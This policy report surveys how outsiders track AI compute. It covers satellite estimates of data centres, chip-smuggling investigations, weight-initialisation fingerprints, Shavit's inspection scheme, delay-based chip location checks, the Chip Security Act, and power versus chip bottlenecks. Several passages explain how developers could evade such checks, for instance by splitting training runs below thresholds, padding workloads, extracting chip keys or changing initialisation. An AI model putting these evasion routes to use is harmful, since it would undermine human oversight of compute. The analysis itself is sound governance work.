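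Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse in satellite images. The chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment, with its large fans, usually has to stand beside the building or on the roof. Backup diesel generators stand in rows along the walls, and an electrical substation is nearby. Free, low-resolution images show when builders clear the land and put on roofs, but counting the fans takes commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

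Public records provide details that the images don't show. Diesel generators pollute, so American data centres normally need an air-quality permit, and the application often lists the number and capacity of the generators. Tax agreements and grid operators' announcements of large new customers also help. But permits describe plans, which change, and many places don't put permits online.

In December 2026 Epoch estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. The rest isn't necessarily hidden, because Epoch concentrates on the largest sites, on the United States and on data centres that opened in 2024 or later. Epoch acknowledges that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of compute. Amazon's standard building can hold tens of thousands of the company's chips but has no obvious fans outside. Most of Epoch's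 searches start with information that owners or reporters have made public, so its success is weak evidence that outsiders could find a site whose owner wanted to hide it.

### From fans to chips

To estimate the power that a building's computers can use, Epoch counts the cooling units and measures their fans:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Epoch then divides the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. For many chips that need is 1.74 times the chip's own rating, so 100 megawatts of IT power would run about 57,000 chips rated at 1,000 watts each.

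Epoch has checked the cooling model against a building at Google's site in Omaha. Images showed seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model estimated their cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. The water flow listed in a permit implies almost exactly the same capacity. Epoch expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure 80 percent of the time, so a site listed at 100 megawatts probably has between 71 and 140. Larger mistakes happen when analysts misidentify the equipment. Epoch first mistook the condensers on a Microsoft building in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size.

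Independent sources help catch such errors. Epoch had six for the data centre that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas. Their figures for the power of each building ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch settled on 147.

The method also works in China, at least for a site that its owner has announced. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of IT power and chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s. Analysts concluded that the first building was running because colour fringes around the fans suggested movement and water vapour later appeared above the towers. At another building, parked cars were a further clue. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* lists the figures used as cross-checks: 286 megawatts for the cooling, 304 for the substation and 230 for the backup generators. The images don't show how full the racks are, so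 Epoch relied on a report that about 76 percent of the racks in the area were in use.

The type of chip can affect an estimate of a site's compute more than the error in the power estimate does. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates that the site has 237 megawatts of power and 199,000 H100e of compute, about 76 percent more compute per megawatt than Horinger. Epoch expects Omaha's power to rise by two-thirds and its compute 4.5-fold by late 2028, as Google installs newer chips. Analysts seldom know which chips a building holds, so they infer them from what the owner was buying a few months before it opened. An owner who replaced a building's old chips with new ones could multiply its compute with little change in satellite images.

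### Chips that nobody could locate

Knowing about large buildings doesn't help much to find chips that have left them. In March 2025 Singapore's law minister, K Shanmugam, said that servers probably containing Nvidia chips had gone to Malaysia, but he did not know for certain whether they had stayed there, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025). A day later Malaysia's trade minister told a journalist that his country didn't know where the servers were, according to Portfolio.hu's *Nvidia-botrány* (2025).

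Officials have been looking into Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, since 2024. More than half of the GPUs it had imported were Blackwells, but Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwells when they visited, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting.

Three governments were still investigating Megaspeed in November 2026. Malaysia was trying to establish whether chips imported by the company's local subsidiary had left the country, according to The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026). Malaysia's prime minister said there was no evidence that they had. In Indonesia, police had searched a Megaspeed site at the FBI's request and found apparently unopened server racks but no GPUs. Investigators believed much of the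 hardware had gone on to China, possibly by private jet, according to an unnamed official cited in The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*. Megaspeed hired a law firm to count its GPUs but did not disclose how many it owned, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

Reporters located some restricted hardware by reading loan documents. According to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia Pares Gains As Report Traces Shipment Of Restricted AI Blackwell Chips* (2026), a Shanghai company had pledged a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips as security for a $14 million loan, and Bloomberg used a public warranty database to trace the rack's serial number to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte. Bloomberg found no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted hardware to that project, and it was unclear whether Washington had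 authorised the shipment. The discovery depended on the borrower disclosing the serial number in a public filing, and few smugglers will do that.

### Dividing a training run among many sites

A developer might also avoid detection by training one model at many small sites. In ordinary training, all the chips exchange updates after every step, and an internet connection is far too slow for that. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps. The sites then exchange compressed summaries of their changes, combine them and continue training.

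In March 2026 the developers of Covenant-72B described it as the product of the largest such run over the public internet so far. Their technical report, *Covenant-72B* (2026), describes a model with 72 billion parameters, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens by participants who could join and leave freely. The usual formula gives:

6 × (72 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (1.1 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP

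The run used a seventh of the compute used to pre-train DeepSeek's V3 and about a thousandth of the estimated compute for Grok 4. It shows that the method works for a fairly large model, but training is hard to keep secret on a network that strangers can join.

A company or government with its own sites and private cables between them would have a better chance. OpenAI had no single cluster big enough for GPT-4.5, so it presumably used several. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025), Epoch AI calculated that developers could split even a 10-gigawatt training run among sites thousands of kilometres apart. This was an engineering estimate rather than a trial, and sites that large would be easy to see from above.

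A developer might be able to hide a smaller run without dividing it among sites. Grok 4's training run, the largest publicly known, took an estimated 246 million H100-hours, which 56,000 H100s could supply in six months. At Omaha's ratio of power to compute, those chips would need about 67 megawatts, so they would fit in one data centre of the size that Epoch is most likely to miss. A run of 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, the size that the trend since 2020 would have reached by September 2026, would need about 400 megawatts. Dividing it among six sites would bring each below 100 megawatts. The developer would still have to obtain chips equivalent to more than 300,000 H100s, and the sellers' records would probably reveal that sooner than satellite images would.

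### What the chips are computing

Even a perfect count of chips puts only an upper limit on the size of a training run. Epoch's figures imply that SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Tennessee, has about 1.1 million H100e of compute, some 14 times as much as Horinger. If all of it trained one model for 90 days at 40 percent of its rated speed, it would perform about 3.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, seven times the estimate for Grok 4. But the owner could instead use it to serve customers or run thousands of small experiments. Epoch often doesn't know who uses a site. For example, it lists Google DeepMind as the user of Omaha but marks this as speculative. Epoch AI's *data centers* also counts buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre, whether or not a network connects them.

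Outsiders therefore depend on developers to disclose what they train, and those with the leading closed models have disclosed less over time. OpenAI gave no compute figure for GPT-6 Astra. Grok 4's training run was still the largest known a year after the model's release.

The European AI Act gives regulators more information. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or of learning that it will. The developer must also document the compute used in training and give the documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but not their compute. An outsider could infer that a listed model probably passed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is a fiftieth of the estimate for Grok 4, but could not tell by how much.

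A cloud company can see more than a satellite because it measures its tenants' power use and network traffic. In pre-training, thousands of chips work in step and exchange updates at regular intervals. Chips that serve a model to users handle separate requests, and their load rises and falls with demand. Software could use these patterns to classify a tenant's work without reading its data, which is called workload classification. Reinforcement learning makes this harder because the chips spend much of their time generating answers, just as they do when serving users. A tenant could also add pointless work to disguise the pattern, so a classifier that does well on honest tenants might fail on those hiding what they do.

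Such a system would also have to identify the tenant. ChinaTalk argues that the US government can't know how China uses compute unless cloud companies are required to identify their customers. The November 2026 rule requires chip sellers to ask about a data centre's customers, but not about what those customers compute.

### Traces of the hardware in published weights

In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, reported that six recent Chinese models with published weights carry traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

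Before training starts, software sets the network's weights to seemingly random numbers generated from a starting number called a seed. A GPU divides this work among many parallel workers, and the number of workers depends on the chip. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* repeats an example in which one worker out of 48 fills positions 1, 49 and 97 in the list of weights. With 40 workers, the same numbers land in positions 1, 41 and 81. Training changes most of the weights but leaves a few untouched, such as those for symbols that never appear in the training text. Anyone who works out the seed and the spacing from these untouched weights can tell how many workers the chip had.

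DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout, then tested his results on real chips. A Blackwell B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek's V4-Flash exactly, and an H100 reproduced none of them. For the older V3, the result was reversed. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, according to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026).

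This is good evidence that DeepSeek had access to Blackwell chips when it created V4-Flash, but it doesn't prove that the company trained the model on them, since a developer can generate the starting values on one machine and train on another. It also doesn't show where the chips were, and in 2026 DeepSeek could have rented them abroad legally. For the other five models, a specially configured AMD chip could have left the same pattern, though DePue considers that very unlikely. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* explains that the method can't distinguish between chips with the same number of processing units. So an H800 that DeepSeek bought legally would probably look the same as a smuggled H100.

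DePue also estimated that the five largest runs used about 12,000 Blackwells in total, including 4,500 for Moonshot's Kimi K3. These estimates depend on assumptions about training time and efficiency, and The Vanguard USA's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* reports that the researchers are not confident in them. DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked his results, but he doesn't name them. By mid-November no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*. Now that the method is public, developers can evade it by generating the starting values differently. It also can't be applied to closed models, so outsiders know more about the hardware used to train Kimi K3 than about the hardware used for most of its American competitors.

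### Shavit's scheme for inspections

All these methods rely on clues that a developer left by accident. A treaty between rivals would need evidence that holds up when one side is trying to cheat. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed a way to produce such evidence that would let inspectors check for forbidden training runs without taking a developer's data or weights.

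1. Governments follow AI chips from the factory and keep a register of who owns each one, so that nobody can build up a large secret stock.
2. Built-in software on each chip occasionally records a short digital fingerprint of the weights in its memory. The fingerprint identifies the weights but doesn't reveal them.
3. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the model saved along the way.
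4. Inspectors choose chips at random and read their fingerprints. The developer has to show which training run each fingerprint came from.
5. The inspectors repeat short stretches of that run, to check that the recorded data and settings really turn one saved copy into the next. They can then judge whether the run broke the rules.

Random sampling limits how many chips inspectors need to check. If a secret run used 1 percent of a country's chips, the chance of missing it after checking *n* chips would be 0.99<sup>n</sup>. With 300 chips, the inspectors would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that took part, provided that the chip had recorded a fingerprint during the run.

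The whole scheme is still a design, and several parts of it are hard to build. Owners must not be able to alter the software that records the fingerprints. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 survey of such proposals, notes that the H100 seems to have some protection against reinstalling old software but considers it probably too weak. Governments might therefore need new chips, and would then have to deal separately with the millions already in use. Repeating part of a training run exactly is also difficult, because small differences between chips can change the results. DePue needed the right type of chip to reproduce even the starting values.

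The chip register is the weakest part at present. The governments that took years to look for Megaspeed's chips don't have one, and China would have to open its chip factories to foreign inspectors. Each side would also have to trust security features designed by the other side's companies. One proposed solution is to put a tamper-resistant processor beside each AI chip to enforce agreed rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how such a device could prove that a chip is in a permitted area without revealing its exact location.

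### Measuring distance by delay

A chip's location has turned out to be much easier to prove than what the chip does. Modern AI chips contain a secret key they can use to prove their identity. In a delay-based location check, a "landmark" server in a known place sends the chip a challenge that only the holder of the key can answer, and measures how long the answer takes.

A server can work out the maximum distance to a chip by timing its reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres away, since the signal must travel both ways. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, needs at least 38 milliseconds to reply to a server there. The chip's owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but nobody can make it seem closer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA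 for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that this makes the check harder to fool than a GPS signal or an internet address.

In practice, indirect routes and congestion delay the replies. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests combining measurements from several landmarks to narrow down the location. The result is usually precise enough to identify a country but not a building. That would be enough for export controls in most places, though distinguishing Hong Kong from Shenzhen would require a very close landmark.

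The main technical danger is that someone extracts a chip's key and installs it in a device near the landmark, so that the device responds while the chip is in another country. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip. A single chip that stops responding may be broken or in storage, but if 50,000 chips stopped responding, officials would know within days that they had something to investigate.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that researchers have built a rudimentary prototype for the H100 and that manufacturers could add the technique to existing chips through a software update. It is much easier for a prototype to work on cooperative machines than on a fleet whose owners stand to make millions by defeating it.

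### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia already sells a product that can do part of this job. In December 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips and can show which country the chips are in. Its use was optional at first. On November 30, 2026, three days before Jensen Huang was due to testify in the Senate, Nvidia said it would require the software at some foreign cloud companies that specialise in AI. Nvidia would also visit sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

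Fleet Intelligence then covered more than 100,000 GPUs. That is real commercial use, but Epoch estimates that Nvidia sold 4.5 million AI chips in 2025 alone. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has disclosed no penalties for customers who don't comply. Nvidia also hasn't published any test of how the software performs when a GPU's owner tries to deceive it.

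The Chip Security Act would require such checks. Members of Congress from both parties introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The bill would also require chipmakers to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill that month, saying its requirements were untested and might not be feasible. Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could certainly meet the requirements, though they never put this in writing. His account comes from Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), and Nvidia hasn't confirmed it. The company's later decision to require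 Fleet Intelligence makes his account more believable.

By November the Senate had included the Chip Security Act in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On December 3 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to add it to the final text. Eastland reported the next day, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that the defence bill still had to pass. Congress has passed one every year for half a century, so the Chip Security Act will probably become law.

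Its effect will depend on which checks the Commerce Department chooses. It directs the department to require either location tracking or some way of monitoring inventories, and Infobae reports that site inspections and sworn statements would also qualify. The defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly used false paperwork and replica servers to defeat checks of that kind. Delay-based checks are harder to evade, and a CSET study in September 2026 found that they were also the cheapest option.

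The act would let officials learn where a chip is but not switch it off. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before operating. Neither law would cover chips that Huawei makes in China.

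## Electricity against chips as the limit on AI compute

The early case for controlling chips assumed that anyone who could get chips could also get the electricity to run them. TechRadar reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in autumn 2025 that he had "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". If many developers were in that position, governments would be restricting chips when those developers already had more than they could power.

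### How to tell which is short

Chips and electricity are useless without each other, so whichever is scarcer sets the limit:

Chips running = the smaller of chips owned and (available power ÷ power per chip)

A company with 120,000 chips and power for only 100,000 gains nothing by buying more chips. Unused chips or unused power would be the most direct evidence of a shortage of the other, but companies seldom reveal how much of either they have. Nadella's remark is a rare exception, but he said he lacked "warm shells", meaning finished buildings with power and cooling, so slow construction may have been as much to blame as the grid.

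Prices are harder to interpret because power plants are a small part of a data centre's cost. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* puts the price of a one-gigawatt data centre at about $30 billion, including $20 billion of chips, and cites an Epoch AI estimate of $3.5 billion for a gas plant to power it. Doubling the plant's price would raise the total cost by only about 10 percent. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky 2026) concludes that companies prepared to pay for chips will probably be able to pay for power too.

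Delivery times are a better guide than prices to what is holding up a project. A builder who orders everything on the same day has to wait for whatever arrives last, and paying more doesn't always make it arrive sooner.

### From megawatts to chips

xAI's first Colossus data centre, in Memphis, has 200,000 chips and uses about 300 megawatts:

300 MW ÷ 200,000 chips = 1.5 kW per chip

Colossus 2 had about 946 megawatts of power in September 2026, when Epoch AI ranked it as the largest AI data centre in operation. That could run about 630,000 chips of the older type, which use 1.5 kilowatts each.

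This conversion is rough, partly because the two power figures are defined differently. A site's "power" can mean what its computers use, what the whole site uses including cooling, or what its owner has arranged to receive. The difference is large, since GPUs account for only about 40 percent of the power in an AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

Newer chips also draw more power but provide more compute per watt. In August 2025 SemiAnalysis, a research firm, counted 119 chillers at Colossus 2 and estimated that they could cool about 200 megawatts of equipment, or roughly 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. At that rate of 1.8 kilowatts per chip, 946 megawatts would run about 520,000 chips. Each has about 2.3 times the rated speed of an H100, so together they would provide about 1.2 million H100e, close to the 1.1 million that Epoch's figures imply. The newer chips therefore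 provide almost twice as much compute from the same electricity. This gives a developer short of power a strong reason to buy the newest chips, which makes them even scarcer.

### What the grid can supply

The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects data centres' electricity demand to grow quickly from a modest level. According to its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data centres together used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, 17 percent more than the year before. Use by those built for AI grew 50 percent. The IEA projects that the total will reach 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3 percent of world electricity demand. Average power draw would rise from 55 gigawatts to 108 over the same period.

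The world can generate that much electricity, but getting it to a particular site by a particular date is difficult. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* noted in 2025 that a company can open a data centre in two to three years, while power systems take longer to expand. The IEA has hardly changed its projection for 2030 since then, even though investment has soared, because it expects shortages of equipment and grid connections to hold back construction.

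A grid operator also needs enough capacity to meet the year's highest demand, with some in reserve. PJM, the largest American grid operator, serves an area from Chicago to New Jersey and buys capacity in advance at auction. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, report that PJM's auction for 2027–28 secured a reserve of 14.4 percent against a target of 20 percent, leaving it about 6.5 gigawatts short. They expect spare capacity across the country to run out by 2027.

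They forecast that American power companies will add only about 15 gigawatts of dependable capacity a year, while builders add 21 gigawatts of data centres in 2026 alone. New solar farms and batteries help less than their size suggests, because solar plants all produce at roughly the same hours and a four-hour battery can't cover a longer shortage. Gas plants are more dependable, but buyers now wait three to four years for turbines and large transformers, up from about 18 months. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* puts the wait for transformers at four to five years.

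One way to find more grid capacity is for data centres to use less power at the busiest times. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the American grid could supply another 76 gigawatts if they cut their yearly consumption by 0.25 percent, the equivalent of switching off for about 22 hours. He adds that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy.

### The Texas queue and the pause

By the summer of 2026, companies had asked ERCOT, which runs the main Texas grid, for 474 gigawatts of new connections. That is five times the state's record demand of 91 gigawatts, according to POWER Magazine's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026). About 90 percent of the requests came from data centres. If all those data centres were built and ran continuously, they would use about 3,700 terawatt-hours a year, four times what the IEA expects all the world's data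 centres to use in 2030.

Most of the requested projects, then, will never be built. A developer can file requests for the same project in several places at little cost and keep whichever connection comes first. Most large projects had to deposit $50,000 per megawatt to enter ERCOT's first joint study, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). For a one-gigawatt site, that is $50 million, less than 0.2% of its likely cost. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's utility commission, said that "a lot of that load will not actually come here", as Kern (2026) reports in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze*. A 2025 Texas law requires applicants to disclose duplicate requests within the state and show that they control a site, but officials were still writing some of the detailed rules in August 2026.

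On August 3 Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in the queue and paused new connections until it was done. *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) cites the research firm BloombergNEF's estimate that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of projects and cost them up to $15 billion. Those projects make up only a tenth of the queue, and the added cost is at most about $300 million per gigawatt, or 1 percent of the price of a large data centre.

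In September Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for these projects as well. He lost the election on November 3 to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until legislators passed new laws. The agency nonetheless resumed its reviews within two weeks, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, though ERCOT's full findings were not due until December 10. The agency's first new permit apparently went to SpaceX for a $24 billion project. The permit covered air pollution and stormwater, so it didn't by itself reopen the grid to new data centres.

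### The shortage of chips and memory

The evidence that chips were short in 2026 is at least as strong. Besides the sold-out factories and packaging lines, there was a shortage of high-bandwidth memory. The IEA says this shortage developed over about six months and expects it to last at least until the end of 2027. The head of SK Hynix expects it to last through 2030. He profits from high memory prices, but he also knows how quickly his company can expand.

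The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists bottlenecks in the supply of both power and chips. Shortages of turbines, transformers, grid connections and transmission lines limit power, while shortages of memory and packaging limit chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million AI chips in 2026. At 1.8 kilowatts each, they would need about 11 gigawatts, and more if many are the newer Rubin type. For comparison, Epoch put all the world's AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

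If Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues are right about 21 gigawatts of new American data centres, the United States alone has room for all those chips, although other kinds of computer will take some of that capacity. NYU DRI, however, reports that builders planned only 12 gigawatts for the year and that nearly half of that was facing delay or cancellation. The remaining 6 gigawatts or so would power 3.3 million GB200s, so Nvidia's customers would have to send the rest of the chips abroad, use them to replace older ones or leave them in storage.

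Nvidia still had a very large order backlog in November 2026, which is hard to reconcile with large numbers of idle chips. A company that couldn't plug in the chips it had would presumably delay its next order, though some buyers may have ordered early to keep their place in line. The most likely explanation is that power delayed particular projects, including some of Microsoft's in 2025, but the industry as a whole would have bought more chips if it could.

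### Generating power on site

Some companies have stopped waiting for a grid connection and generate their own electricity on site. Engineers call these generators "behind the meter" because they are on the site's side of the meter where it joins the grid. Most are gas turbines, piston engines or fuel cells. Some sites use them until a grid connection arrives, and others have no connection at all.

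*What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) argues that on-site power has become an affordable alternative to grid power. It estimates that a plant for one gigawatt of computing costs about $5 billion, and says the same gigawatt can earn $100 billion a year by serving AI models. At that rate, less than three weeks' revenue would pay for the plant.

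That revenue figure must be a best case, because if each of the 30 gigawatts in use at the end of 2025 had earned as much, AI companies would have been taking in $3 trillion a year. But even if a gigawatt earned a tenth of that figure, the plant would pay for itself in six months, and few companies would give up years of business to avoid that expense.

On-site power has also become cheaper because developers now accept more downtime. Ordinary data centres are meant to run 99.999 percent of the time, which allows about five minutes of failure a year and requires a lot of backup equipment. Many of Meta's AI data centres are meant to run 99 percent of the time, which allows three and a half days of failure a year, and have no backup generators. Holbrook and colleagues count 22 manufacturers that have won large orders for off-grid data centres, up from 12 a year earlier. Eliahou Ontiveros and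 colleagues say that overcoming the turbine shortage proved "far easier than many had feared".

The IEA is more doubtful about on-site power. A data centre without a grid connection has no backup when a generator fails, so the agency calculates that it needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than its demand. OpenAI's off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, fits that estimate. Its 500-odd engines of 4.25 megawatts each total at least 2.1 gigawatts, for 1.4 gigawatts of computing, though cooling uses some of the difference. The load can also swing by more than half within a second, and smoothing it requires batteries. Turbine orders rose 70 percent in 2025, and the IEA is unsure whether on-site plants will be quicker than a grid connection when so many companies want them at once.

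So far companies have ordered far more on-site power equipment for AI than they have switched on. SemiAnalysis, which publishes pro-gas reports and sells forecasts of this market to investors, tracks firm orders for 75 gigawatts. Holbrook and colleagues expect on-site power to supply only about 3 gigawatts of American computing by the end of 2026. The IEA used satellite tracking and found builders clearing land or constructing at about a fifth of planned American projects. It forecasts 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site power worldwide by 2030.

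In one of the fastest projects, xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre into operation in 122 days. More typically, developers ask for on-site plants to start in 2027 or 2028, whereas a grid connection might slip towards 2030. On-site generation seems to have removed cost as an obstacle and shortened the wait for power by perhaps two or three years, but has not eliminated it.

### China and the Gulf

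China is short of chips for AI rather than electricity, the opposite of the United States. Fortune (2025) reported that Rui Ma, an analyst of Chinese technology, toured the country's AI centres in 2025 and found that people there regarded energy for AI as a "solved problem". The Washington Examiner's *Energy, infrastructure, and America’s hidden arms race with China* reports that the government has encouraged companies since 2022 to build data centres in the western provinces, where energy is abundant and the climate cooler.

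Chinese developers need the extra electricity because their chips use more of it for the same work. Huawei's campus at Horinger has about 2.1 kilowatts of IT power for each H100e, compared with roughly 0.8 for the GB200s at Colossus 2. But even at Horinger's rate, all the Ascend chips that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026 would need less than 2 gigawatts, about twice the power of Colossus 2. China can easily supply that. Cheap electricity makes inefficient chips more usable, but it doesn't increase the number of chips that SMIC and CXMT can make parts for.

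The American shortage also gives China some leverage, because Beijing could restrict some of the power equipment that American builders are waiting for, as Washington restricts the chips that China lacks. According to NYU DRI, China is the world's largest producer of the transformers, switchgear and substations that connect data centres to the grid. The IEA says some power equipment for advanced data centres relies on critical inputs from a few countries, notably China.

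The Gulf states have gas, sunshine and capital, but they make no advanced chips and need American approval to import them. War added another risk in 2026. Epoch AI judged in April that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the growth of compute, though it could slow construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. The IEA reports that armed forces have attacked data centres in conflict zones. Cheap energy may therefore not be enough to attract a company planning to install $20 billion of chips.

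### Power as a control point

A developer that wants to use large amounts of power usually needs approval for a grid connection, an air permit for its generators, or both. Each application names a fixed site that officials can visit, and they can refuse it before anyone has installed a chip. The Texas pause took a single letter from the governor and applied to every data centre in ERCOT's queue, whatever its size, whereas export officials took more than two years to blacklist Megaspeed.

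Texas can cut off a data centre that is already running. Its 2025 law requires grid companies to reduce power to large new customers when a power shortage forces them to disconnect others.

However, the people who hold this power have little interest in AI. In its audit, Texas asked developers about water, noise, traffic, tax breaks and who owned each project, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). The ownership answers could help someone tracking compute, but the state didn't ask what the computers would do, and its pause applied equally to cryptocurrency mines and AI laboratories. Utilities and state officials answer to local customers and voters, so they can be very strict about local effects such as water use without having a view on AI training.

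Developers can also choose where to build. The Texas pause on data centre connections probably didn't cover sites that generated all their own power, or the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's grid. xAI put the computers of Colossus 2 in Tennessee and its power plant just across the border in Mississippi. Mississippi let the turbines run for up to a year without an air permit, an exemption that opponents are challenging in federal court, and approved a permanent 1.2-gigawatt plant in March 2026. New York began a year-long halt on similar projects in July 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*, but a company turned away there can apply in another state or country. Unless many governments act together, limits on power move data centres to the places that approve and build fastest.

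Splitting a training run across several sites further weakens local limits on electricity. Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*. A developer that is refused a gigawatt at one site could look for several smaller supplies elsewhere. The Texas rules for large customers start at 75 megawatts, slightly more than a six-month training run of Grok 4's size would need.

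## What the gap between American and Chinese models shows

Controlling chips makes sense only if a developer with less compute ends up with less capable AI. The export controls come close to a natural experiment on this premise, in which an outside event deprives one group of something and spares another. From October 2022, Washington restricted chips for Chinese developers but not for American ones, so the gap between their models should show how much the missing chips affected capability. The comparison is messy because Chinese developers kept getting American chips and the two groups differed in money and experience from the start.

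### How much compute China has

In spring 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies had bought, made or rented chips equivalent to 2.8 million H100s, with a 90 percent interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. It converted each chip by its rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic and did not subtract chips that had since broken.

| Source of compute | H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
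| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1.3 million |

The total is 14 percent of the roughly 20 million H100e that Epoch AI estimated for the whole world, so everyone else had about six times as much. Without the rented chips, the ratio is about ten. (In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error that had inflated its world total by about 5 percent, too little to matter here.) 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, from December 2026, says the United States alone has roughly 16 times China's computing power. It may define the two sides differently, and any such figure soon goes out of date because world capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI.

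A second ChinaTalk article estimated the number of Chinese AI chips from the work that the country's AI systems do. It estimated that serving users keeps 237,000 H100e busy around the clock, and that the country needs at least 558,000 once spare capacity and training are included. It then assumed that a fifth of all Chinese AI chips are working at any moment, which again gives a total of 2.8 million. The match offers limited reassurance because the total depends heavily on that assumed share. It would be 5.6 million if a tenth of the chips were working, and 1.9 million if three-tenths were.

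A single total also doesn't show what the chips are good for. China bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100e, but according to ChinaTalk an H20 may be better than an H100 for serving users. ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese developers can use chips rented abroad for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. That objection seems weak, since a developer can send its data to Malaysia once and train there.

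### Measuring a lag in months

A model's lag is the time since the leading models were as good as it is. Developers release models at intervals, so a leading model rarely matches it exactly. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, describes three solutions: counting from the leading model just above it in performance, counting from the one just below, or fitting a smooth line through all the leading models.

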